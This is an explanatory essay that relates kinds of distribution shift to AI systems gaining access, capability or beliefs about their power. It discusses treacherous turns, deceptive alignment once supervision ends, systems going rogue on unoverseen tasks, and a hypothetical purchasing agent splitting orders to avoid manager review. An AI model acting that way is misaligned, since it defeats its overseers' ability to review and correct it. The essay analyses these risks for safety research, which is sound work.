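# Is a gain in power or capability a distribution shift, and of which kind?

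## Kinds of distribution shift and what each says about a trained model

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it encounters later. A typical example, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a vision model that learned from daytime photographs and then has to work at night. Writers on AI safety also use the term when an AI system that behaved well with few permissions or modest skills becomes able to do much more. In the scenario they call the treacherous turn, a system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong enough to succeed, and they often say that such a system has encountered a distribution shift.

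Calling a gain in power a distribution shift settles little, because the term covers several different things. Some shifts expose errors that the model had all along, and its developers could have estimated the damage from data they already held. Other shifts make right answers wrong, which developers could not have predicted from old data. What a gain in power shows about a system therefore depends on which kind of shift it is. The definitions come from work on classifiers, so we start there.

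### The standard kinds

A classifier takes an input X, such as a photograph, and returns a guess at the output Y, such as "cat" or "dog". The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each pair of input and correct output. There are two ways to factor it:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

On the first line, P(X) is the frequency of each input, and P(Y|X) is the probability that each output is correct given the input. On the second line, P(Y) is the frequency of each class, and P(X|Y) is the frequency of each input within a class. Both lines are true of any joint distribution, but the choice between them matters when one factor changes and the other stays the same.

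Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reviewed a literature with inconsistent terms and proposed the definitions that many later papers cite. They define distribution shift, which they call dataset shift, as any case in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and test. Here "test" means whatever data the model receives after training. They factor the joint distribution according to the direction of cause. In credit card fraud, the customer's behavior (x) determines the label (y), so they use P(y|x)P(x). In medical diagnosis, the disease (y) causes the symptoms (x), so they use P(x|y)P(y).

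In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. "Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable. The term "covariate shift" goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Shimodaira had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the mix of people or conditions in the sample differs from that in the population. For example, a cat in a cartoon is still a cat, but a classifier trained only on photographs may not recognize it.

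In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, a patient with the symptom has an 80% chance of being sick. In a clinic where only a tenth are sick, the chance is about 31%. The best guess for a patient with the symptom therefore changes from sick to healthy, even though the symptom is as common within each group as before. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) describes a correction based on Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the old predicted probability of each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one.

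Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and output. In problems of the first type, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives as examples the diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the names of soft drinks, since the correct word for the same drink varies across the United States.

In the remaining class, the frequency of inputs and the correct outputs change together. The same textbook chapter gives an example, though it does not classify it this way. A lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts to lend by footwear. Soon everyone wears Oxfords. The inputs have changed, and so has the link between Oxfords and repayment, since the new wearers are no more creditworthy than before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such mixed shifts rarer than the others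 and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, count mixed shifts as concept shift and see no reason to think them rare. A uniform displacement of all the data, which a sensor might produce, is enough to cause one.

The literature uses these names inconsistently, so it is safer to check the equation. Souza and colleagues point out that researchers on data streams use "concept drift" for any change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found an earlier definition of covariate shift under which P(Y|X) changes, whereas the usual definition holds it fixed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. That requires P(X) to change too, so the definition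 describes covariate shift. In the course notes *Distribution shift*, Wong (2022) illustrates label shift with experts who realize that they have been calling a dog a cat, which is concept shift by the 2012 definitions. The 2012 paper's closing summary also misprints its own definition of label shift, giving P(y|x) instead of P(x|y).

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that the popular categories of covariate shift and label shift are each too narrow on their own for common tasks, and studies a broader class in which the two occur one after the other.

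### One model, two shifts

An invented example shows why the kind of shift matters. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. In training, 90% of its inputs are of a common type, which it gets wrong 2% of the time, and 10% are of a rare type, which it gets wrong 30% of the time. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

If the mix changes so that the rare type makes up 90% of cases, that is a covariate shift, because every question keeps its correct answer. Flipping half of the correct answers to the common questions at random, with the mix unchanged, is a concept shift. The model's error on the common type is then 50%, whatever it answers.

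| Situation | Common inputs: share | Common inputs: error | Rare inputs: share | Rare inputs: error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 2% | 10% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Covariate shift | 10% | 2% | 90% | 30% | 27.2% |
| Concept shift | 90% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 48% |

The model gives the same answer to the same question in all three rows. Under covariate shift, the model was already weak on rare inputs, but its average error rate was too low to show it. A developer who tested the rare inputs separately would have found the 30% error rate. Under concept shift, testing beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because nearly all the model's answers to the common questions were right by the old standard. Half of them are wrong by the new one.

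This difference also affects whether a model needs correction. Covariate shift doesn't change the ideal answer to each input, so a classifier that already gives the true probability of each class for every input needs no correction, as Heiser and colleagues note. A classifier that doesn't may do worse after the shift. Concept shift changes the ideal answer for at least some inputs, so even a model that was perfect before the shift has to change.

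### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift the 27.2% can be had from training data alone, by a method that statisticians call importance weighting. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x),

which is how much more or less often the input x occurs later than it did in training. In the example the weight of a rare input is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and that of a common one is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

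Take 1,000 labeled examples from the training distribution that the model did not learn from. About 900 are common, with 18 mistakes among them, and 100 are rare, with 30 mistakes. The plain count is 48 mistakes in 1,000, or 4.8%. The weighted count is 18 × 1/9 + 30 × 9 = 272, or 27.2%. The reason it works fits on one line, if err(x) stands for the model's error rate on input x:

Σ P_test(x) err(x) = Σ P_train(x) w(x) err(x)

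The training frequency cancels with the denominator of the weight. This step requires err(x) to be the same before and after the shift, which is true under covariate shift if the model does not change.

Developers can apply the weights when they evaluate a model or when they train it. Shimodaira applied them in training and showed that, for large samples, this ratio is the best weight if the family of models is too simple to include the true model. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) states the general result that the weights make the training objective an unbiased estimate of the expected loss under the test distribution.

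In practice, developers don't know the ratio and have to estimate it. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes training a second classifier to tell training inputs from later ones, then computing the weights from its output. This method needs the later inputs but not their labels, so a developer who wants the estimate before the shift has to know or guess the new mix of inputs.

The estimate can also be unstable. In the example, 30 mistakes on 100 rare inputs account for 270 of the 272 weighted mistakes, and 25 mistakes instead of 30 would have lowered the estimate from 27.2% to 22.7%. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a common remedy for training: raising each weight to a power between zero and one, which brings large and small weights closer together. The textbook chapter caps the weights instead. Both methods introduce some bias but make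 the results more stable.

#### Inputs that training never contained

The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs that have non-zero probability in training. The importance weight is undefined for inputs outside the support, because it divides by their training probability, which is zero. Reweighting the training examples can't represent these inputs because none of the examples contain them.

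*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines support over pairs of input and label. If the training support covers the test support, the importance-weighted risk equals the true risk for every classifier. If part of the test support lies outside the training support, the weighted risk is always lower than the true risk, because it leaves out the positive loss on that part.

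In the toy example, suppose later cases are 50% common, 20% rare and 30% of a type absent from training. Weighting the training data to match gives an error of 0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7% from the common and rare cases. The new type adds 0.3 times its own error rate, so the true error could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The training data cannot narrow that range without some assumption about how the model generalizes.

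Fang and colleagues illustrate this with data scattered over a grid of four squares, only two of which were covered in training. Importance weighting produced a good classifier in one version of the task and failed completely in another. Their own method did well in both by using four extra labeled points, one from each square, which gave it labeled examples from the new region. It splits the test data into a part inside the training support, which it weights, and a part outside, which it adds directly to the training set.

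Missing support can also make it unclear whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift. A covariate shift requires P(Y|X) to be the same in training and at test, but the training distribution does not determine P(Y|X) for inputs with zero training probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift is therefore ill-defined when the supports do not match. They replace it with a measure that pairs each test input mainly with nearby training inputs and compares their labels. This measure is well-defined, but it depends on a choice of what counts as near.

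#### Changed answers

Importance weighting also fails under concept shift, for a simpler reason. In the third row of the table, the mix of inputs is the same as in training, so every weight is 1 and the weighted estimate is still 4.8%, a tenth of the true error. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example: if the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the photographs would look exactly as before, so someone would have to collect new labels. When the concept changes slowly, a few more training steps on fresh data may be enough, but when it changes suddenly and completely, there is little hope, according to the chapter, of doing better than training again from scratch.

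Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, notes that covariate shift and label shift are impossible to tell apart from labeled training data and unlabeled test data, provided the supports are compatible. Anyone who names the kind of shift before the test labels arrive is therefore relying on a belief about what causes what.

### Systems that act

An AI agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph does not affect the next photograph. A trained agent's policy is the function it uses to turn observations into actions. The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.

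For a coffee boiler's controller, the state is the water temperature, and the actions are to heat or to wait. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next temperature, given the current temperature and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier. The reward is a number for each step, which might be higher when the water is near the right temperature. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + .... Reinforcement learning is training to find a policy with a high expected total.

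Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote about classification, so applying their terms to agents requires saying what X and Y are. X is what the policy receives, either the current observation or, if the system remembers them, the whole history of observations and actions. Y is the correct action. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* partly applies these terms to traffic lights, with X as the number of vehicles in each lane. A change in traffic volume can produce a covariate shift. But what happens in the few minutes after a given count of waiting cars can also be very different from what happened in training.

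The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what the model can observe. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proved that a covariate shift can stop being one when the inputs lose information. In the yes-or-no example, if "yes" is correct for 10% of common inputs and 80% of rare ones, both before and after the mix changes, the change is a covariate shift for a model that is given the type. If the type is hidden and all inputs look alike, "yes" is correct for 17% of them in training and 73% later. The same change is then a concept shift, because the visible input is the same but the probability that "yes" is correct has changed.

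An agent's actions also affect its own P(X). A policy that heats the boiler more often encounters hot water more often, even if the boiler hasn't changed. This is one reason off-policy reinforcement learning, which uses data from one policy to evaluate or train another, is one of the standard settings for covariate shift.

#### What counts as correct

Developers can check a classifier's answers against labels, but the standard for a correct action is less obvious. In an MDP, the correct action could be defined as the one that leads to the highest expected total reward. However, the training reward may be high for outcomes nobody wanted, and a policy that exploited this flaw would count as correct. For questions about safety, the better standard is what the system's designers would endorse in that situation.

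Such a standard can apply outside the training support, because designers can have a view about a situation that never came up in training. When they do, it makes sense to ask whether the correct action is the same as before, even though the training distribution doesn't determine the answer. If the designers disagree or have no settled view, the standard is vague, and so is the classification.

It also follows that Y is the action the system should take, so the action it does take does not determine the kind of shift. Suppose an agent follows an instruction during tests and later ignores the same kind of instruction in circumstances it can recognize as different. If the designers would have wanted it to comply both times, the correct output has stayed the same, and the agent has failed under covariate shift. The change in the agent's own output does not make this concept shift.

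#### The model stays fixed

Every definition so far compares two distributions, one from training and one from later, and none includes the model. The model comes in only when someone asks how the shift changes its error, and that comparison uses the same model on both distributions. Heiser and colleagues are unusually explicit about this. They consider a classifier trained before the shift. Its owners cannot retrain it and can only adjust its outputs.

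Suppose instead that the distribution stays the same and an engineer replaces the model. The new model errs on 1% of common inputs and 60% of rare ones, so its overall error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%, up from 4.8%. Neither P(X) nor P(Y|X) has changed, so by the definitions there has been no distribution shift of any kind, although users receive different answers. The old model's mistakes, whether or not they are reweighted, cannot be used to predict the new model's, because err(x) is now a different function.

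When an owner gives a system new permissions, its parameters may stay the same, in which case the comparison of two distributions applies directly. Further training changes the parameters. The "sharp left turn" is the claim that capabilities will at some point generalize far beyond training while alignment does not. It is largely about systems changed by further training, so the comparison also involves two different models.

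## What changes when a system gains power or capability

People call an AI system "more powerful" after at least three kinds of change. Its owner may have given it more access, which means permissions, tools, resources or a better position. Further training may have raised its capability, which is what it can achieve with a given amount of access. Or its inputs may now suggest that it can do more than before. Power is the range of outcomes a system can bring about, so it depends on both access and capability. A system's belief about its power is separate from both, and the system can act on that belief even when it is false.

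### Access, capability and belief

Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. She has the general ability to serve, because she has learned how, but lacks the specific ability to serve in her current situation. Giving her a racquet, a ball and a court changes her access but not her skill. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) applies the distinction to AI. The claim that GPT-4 can pass a bar exam is about a general ability, so it doesn't depend on whether GPT-4 has been given an exam to take.

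The encyclopedia also distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. The distinction fits software well because software can be copied exactly. Two copies of a model, one with internet access and one without, have the same narrow abilities but different wide ones.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates capabilities, which are intrinsic to an AI system, from affordances and permissions, which are extrinsic. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* describes affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that a system has. Permissions are what the system's developers authorize it to do. To post on a social media site, for example, a system needs both a connection to the site and permission to post, and "access" covers both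 requirements. A permission limits a system's power only if something enforces it. If a company's rules forbid large orders but its payment software would accept them, an agent can already place them, and the rule affects only what the agent should do.

Each of the three can change without the others. Only access grew for the tennis player, and the same can happen with a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the examples of a database that supplies information absent from training and an outside service that carries out an operation the model could otherwise only describe. The model's parameters stay the same in both. The paper adds that extra resources don't always increase harmful influence, because they may be unreliable or irrelevant to the task, and some make a system easier to monitor.

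A system can gain capability without gaining power, as when a company puts a better model behind its customer service bot and leaves the bot's permissions unchanged. The new model may use those permissions in ways that the old one never did and nobody had planned, such as combining a refund with a discount.

An AI system's belief about its power here means whatever its decisions depend on when it judges what it can do. This belief may come from training, instructions or results the system has seen. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran an experiment that comes close to changing only this belief. They offered language models nine contracts in a row, each for a programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and it could see its earlier results. They chose the tasks so that each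 model had a 50% chance of being able to solve the next one, so accepting every contract would bring no profit on average.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as its results came in, taking about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had not become better at predicting which tasks it could solve, and its parameters had not changed. GPT 4.1 received the same kind of results but kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The experiment doesn't isolate belief perfectly, because Claude Sonnet 3.5's stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of strong risk aversion.

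Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its chances of success. Each model's decisions were roughly rational given its own estimates, so the models acted on inflated estimates of what they could do. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, after finishing its tasks, put its success rate at 77% when the true rate was 22%. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they warn that later models could quickly become better at judging themselves.

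### A formal definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they give this a precise meaning in a Markov decision process. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward that any policy can get from a starting state s. An agent in a powerful state can do well by many different reward functions, so the definition averages the optimal value over a distribution D of them:

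POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from D, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control its starting state. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Their own example has three starting states, which we can call shutdown, left and right. From shutdown, the agent can only stay there. From left, it can visit a second state but has to come straight back. From right, it can move to a second state and stay there. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. We write a for the starting state's reward and b for the second state's reward.

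In shutdown the agent gets a at every step, so the formula reduces to the average of a, which is 1/2. From the right state, the agent can get the larger of a and b at every later step. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the right state's power is 2/3. From the left state, an agent that prefers the second room can be there only every other step. The left state's power is therefore (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

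| Starting state | What the agent can do | Result if a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 | Power (average over all rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Left | Stay, or visit the second room every other step | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Right | Stay, or move to the second room for good | 0.80 | 0.67 |

If a is larger than b, the agent stays put and all three states give the same result. The extra option raises the average only because it is sometimes better.

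The ranking depends on the distribution D. If only shutdown carries a reward, shutdown has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each distribution with its permutations, in which the states swap rewards. They prove that if one state's options include a relabeled copy of another's, the permutations that give the first state more power than the second are at least as numerous as those that give it less.

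*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that facts about permutations reveal little about how a given agent will behave, since the agent acts on its own values and not on permuted ones. The paper also describes a variant that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal, although an agent there can't affect anything outside. The objection concerns predictions of behavior, but it also exposes a problem with the measure, because a state's power depends partly on how many separate states the modeler draws, and some of them may make no difference to anyone else.

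#### An optimal agent

The definition also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal, so it doesn't measure capability. An expert and a novice in the same state have the same power, and training can't raise it. Power changes only with the state, the available actions, or the effects of those actions.

Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they replace the optimal policy with a function, "pol", that gives the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal.

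They illustrate it with an agent that first goes left or right and then ends up in one of five final states. Two are on the left and are easy to reach. Three are on the right, but two of those each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number, and every other action on the right leads to the third. Suppose again that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that γ is so close to 1 that only the final state matters. With the same access, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that can reach the three easy states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6.

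Which side gives more power also depends on the agent. The optimal agent has more power on the right (3/4, against 2/3 on the left), while the agent that can't find the two hard states has more on the left (2/3, against 1/2 on the right). So the same new access can add a lot to one system's power and little or nothing to another's.

In this version, an agent can gain power by improving its policies (capability) or by moving to a better state (access). Belief isn't treated separately. The second agent has less power because it doesn't know which actions lead to the hard states, and telling it would raise its power just as practice would.

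### Changes that are neither a gain nor a loss

Both versions of the formula give every state a number, so any change in an agent's position would count as a gain, a loss or neutral. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that this classification is too simple if "power" is supposed to predict what agents will choose. He asks whether power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning something useful for a wide range of final goals.

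He models an agent's position as a decision tree that ends in one of several outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and the agent's power is the set of lotteries it can bring about through its choices. In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

Tarsney then considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose utility function is drawn at random. He assumes that the draw favors no outcome in advance, excludes no region of possible utility functions, and almost certainly produces an agent that cares which outcome occurs. Given a choice between two positions, such an agent is more likely to pick the one with the larger set of lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent picks that position with probability 1. An all-purpose resource such as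 money might, with some idealization, expand the set in this way.

Most real choices involve trade-offs in which neither set contains the other. Tarsney also tried comparisons that ignore which particular outcomes an agent can affect, and these rank more pairs of positions. But he proved that no relation can rank every pair and still be a convergent instrumental goal.

His proof uses two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. Suppose the agent is easy to please, so that one outcome is worth 0 to it and the rest are worth 1. Its expected utility is 1 in the first position, where it rules out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, for which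 one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second.

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The assumptions about the random draw allow almost all agents to be of either type, so whichever position someone ranks higher, most agents choose the other under some permissible distribution. If a company replaces a system's right to veto one supplier with a way to favor one, the system's access has changed. But we would need to know more about its goals to say whether it has gained or lost power in a sense that predicts its choices.

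The formula from Turner and colleagues avoids the gap only by fixing a distribution of reward functions, and even then, higher power may not predict which action is optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power is an average, so large gains under some reward functions can outweigh smaller losses under most of them.

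Tarsney argues that predictions are stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It makes every lottery available, so no other option can be better for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the set of available lotteries makes only a small difference to the expected utility the agent can achieve. An agent might still forgo such power if seeking it would require great sacrifices or if the agent's prospects without it are already very good.

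He thinks we may learn relatively little from the theory about what agents will do in a world where many compete and even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power. He also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have goals like those of his random agents. Most gains in access that companies give their systems today, such as a bigger budget or another tool, fall far short of absolute power. To predict how a system will respond to one of these gains, developers need to know what it learned in training and exactly what has changed.

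### A purchasing agent and four changes

In a hypothetical example, a company trains an agent to buy office supplies. For each request, the agent observes what the staff want, the prices and its spending limit, which is always between $100 and $500 in training. It can place an order, ask a manager or decline the request. The payment system holds any order above the limit until a manager has reviewed it. The designers want the agent to get what the staff need at a reasonable price, and to have a manager look at any purchase that is unusual or large for the company.

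The company then makes one of four changes, each starting from the same trained agent:

- Change A: the company raises the limit to $50,000 and tells the agent.
- Change B: the company lifts the limit without telling the agent.
- Change C: the company gives the agent a tool for signing contracts.
- Change D: the company trains the agent's model further, and the agent becomes more skilled.

| Change | Observations | Correct action | Available actions | Policy |
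|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Show a limit that never came up in training | Follows the same standard, given the limit shown | Same kinds, but larger orders go through | Same |
| B | Same as before, at first | Can differ for the same observation | Same kinds, but larger orders go through | Same |
| C | Include a description of the new tool | Can now be to sign a contract | One new kind | Same |
| D | Same as before, at first | Same | Same | Different |

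Change A affects both the agent's access and its belief. The agent has more money to spend, and its observations include a number from outside the training range. The designers still want the same behavior for each observation, counting the limit as part of the observation, so A is the natural candidate for covariate shift. If the company sent the message but left the payment system as it was, only the agent's belief would change. A tester might do this to see how the agent would behave with more money, without giving it any.

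In change B, the agent's access grows but its belief about that access stays the same. Suppose the staff ask for a $2,000 printer and the agent's stated limit is $500. In training, the agent could safely place the order because the payment system would hold it for a manager. After the change, the same order goes through without review. The agent observes the same thing as before, but placing the order may no longer be correct, so B is the natural candidate for concept shift. The agent could discover its new power by accident when a large order goes through.

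People too can have power without noticing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all go along with any suggestion. Each of them could get any topping by suggesting it, whether or not they realize it.

If the payment system accepts the same orders after A and B, the two changes increase the agent's power equally under Turner and colleagues' original definition. An optimal agent would use the higher limit whether or not anyone had mentioned it. A trained agent that relies on the number it observes might place large orders after A but behave as before after B. The definition does little to predict how the agent will respond, because A and B differ only in what the agent observes.

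Change C adds a kind of action that the agent could not take in training. The agent can now commit the company to years of payments with a single signature, so its tasks can run longer and its mistakes can cost more. The change is a clear gain in power by the simplest of Tarsney's comparisons, since the agent keeps all its old options and gets new ones.

In Change D, the company replaces the policy but leaves the limit, the tools and the messages as they were. The agent may now negotiate better prices. It may also find that it can avoid a manager's review by splitting a $900 purchase into two orders of $450. The payment system would always have accepted the two orders, but the old policy never tried this. The agent's power is therefore unchanged under the original definition but has grown under the version with "pol". Replacing the policy is not a distribution shift under the standard definitions.

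A gain in power can mean a change in what an agent observes, which action is correct, which actions are available, or the policy that chooses among them. Companies often make several of these changes at once, for example when they release a better model with new tools. There is no reason to expect one kind of distribution shift to fit all of these changes.

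## More power as covariate shift

Change A, in which the purchasing agent learns that its spending limit is now $50,000, puts an old policy in a new situation. Many arguments about powerful AI treat a gain in power in the same way. Such a gain is a covariate shift if the first two of these premises are true, and the third makes it possible to predict something from that:

1. The system's observations reveal its new power.
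2. Given a full description of the situation, the right action is the same before and after the gain.
3. The policy is the same function before and after the gain.

The third premise doesn't affect the label, but it does affect predictions, because the system's record from before the gain comes from the old policy.

### The premises applied to change A

The agent's observations include the $50,000 limit, so they reveal part of its new power. The agent can see how large an order will go through without review, but not whether an accountant checks the statement at the end of the month. When power is hidden, as in change B, the first premise is false.

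The right action for each situation also stays the same, as long as the limit counts as part of the situation. Suppose the staff ask for desks worth $20,000. Under the old limit, the agent could place the order because the payment system would hold it for a manager. Under the new limit, the order would go through, so the agent should ask a manager first. These are different inputs with different correct answers, and the designers could have given both answers before the change. But if the company raised the limit because it no longer wanted managers to review furniture, its standard changed too, and the second premise is false.

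Adding the company's current wishes to the description of the situation could save the premise, because the right action would then stay the same almost by definition. But if nobody has told the agent about those wishes, its observations no longer contain everything that matters, which puts the first premise in doubt instead. A fuller description makes it easier for the right action to stay the same but harder for the system to observe everything described.

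The third premise is true of change A because the company didn't retrain the agent. It is also true of an agent that remembers its earlier results and acts on them, because its history is part of its input. It stops being true if the company keeps training the agent on its new purchases. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume for simplicity that training ends before deployment, so that they can describe what happens when a policy reaches new settings. This approximation is better when power grows quickly compared with the pace of retraining. If the limit rises overnight and the company retrains once a month, the old policy handles the first month of large orders.

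### Safe and dangerous inputs

Writers on AI risk usually don't say which kind of distribution shift they mean. In online debates about scheming, for example, people sometimes count the arrival of a real opportunity to seize power as a separate distribution shift, alongside ordinary ones such as a new task. If the premises are true, it follows from the definitions that such a shift is a covariate shift, but these writers don't say so themselves.

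The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this idea in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He calls an input dangerous if it gives the system a real option to go rogue successfully, for example by escaping human control. Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs, but they also need it to behave well on the dangerous ones it will encounter. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that this move from safe to dangerous inputs can be thought of as a kind of distributional shift. The shift need not coincide with the start of deployment. A training environment is already a dangerous input if it has a security hole that would let the system copy itself elsewhere, while a deployed system under enough oversight may encounter only safe inputs.

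Carlsmith uses "input" to mean the system's whole situation, including its history and its options, whereas the X in P(X) is only what the policy receives. The situation can therefore change while X stays the same. He imagines a lab that has the resources to oversee only some of a system's tasks, where the overseen tasks look the same to the system as the rest. The tasks without oversight are dangerous inputs in his sense, but the system observes nothing different, so the first premise is false and this isn't a covariate shift under the standard definitions. If the system finds a way to tell which tasks the lab is watching, the premise becomes true.

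His main case is a system whose capabilities stay fixed while its options grow, as the third premise requires. He compares it to giving a person who seems very nice the chance to kill you and take your money. He thinks it is easier to predict what that person will do than what they would do with the same chance after taking a drug that raises their intelligence. So he wants developers to raise a system's capabilities only where it has no dangerous options, and to test it thoroughly before giving it dangerous options.

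Benjamin Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that nobody can directly observe an agent's true goal, so the practical question is whether good behavior in one situation generalizes to others. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips may obey the law while it has no opportunity to break it, or while people are supervising it. Plaut therefore sees leaving supervision as a critical distribution shift that activates deceptive alignment, in which an agent strategically pretends to be aligned. Leaving supervision is also a gain in power, because the supervisors can no longer stop the agent.

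Plaut lists several failures that his framework doesn't cover. Some already happened in training, where developers either missed them because they were rare or saw them and accepted them. Others come from the interaction of several agents, each of which behaves safely on its own. He also thinks the technical problems behind privacy concerns are largely unrelated to distribution shift.

Gains in power can produce both rare failures and failures of interaction. If a new permission makes a rare situation common, the change is a covariate shift, as in the toy example. But the system already made errors on those inputs when they were rare, so the errors are not misgeneralization in Plaut's sense. For a failure of interaction, suppose a company runs a thousand copies of its purchasing agent, and together they buy up a supplier's stock and leave a hospital without gloves. Plaut accepts that an increase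 in the number of agents is a type of distribution shift, but no single copy has misgeneralized.

### Inputs that nobody can safely sample

Testing unfamiliar inputs in advance is sometimes easy. For a week, a company could let its purchasing agent place $20,000 orders with a supplier that has agreed to cancel them.

By contrast, a test in a real situation of catastrophic power risks the outcome developers want to rule out, and they may not get a second try. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Since developers have to keep such situations out of training, the situations lie outside the support of the training distribution, where importance weighting is impossible.

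Suppose a system will face 1,000 dangerous situations and has a 0.1% chance of going rogue in each, independently of the others. The chance that it goes rogue at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance per situation is below 0.1%, developers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They can't run those trials on a system that could take control of the lab during one of them.

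Missing support also means that the training data may not determine the correct action, even when the designers know what it is. Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and later finds a vase there. The robot's training data is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The second premise still holds, because the designers would have said "don't break it" at any time. The robot never received that information. Plaut proposes training agents to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

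The sampling problem gets worse as a system becomes more capable. Carlsmith points out that safe test inputs become scarcer unless developers also get better at restricting the system's options. A system skilled enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one skilled enough at hacking might be dangerous to run behind most available cybersecurity. The same chat window or server could have been a safe test input for a weaker system. Other inputs are hard to get even when they would be safe. Nobody can currently show a system a world in which someone has really cured cancer, or train it on large numbers of tasks that each take many months.

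#### Evidence from outside the support

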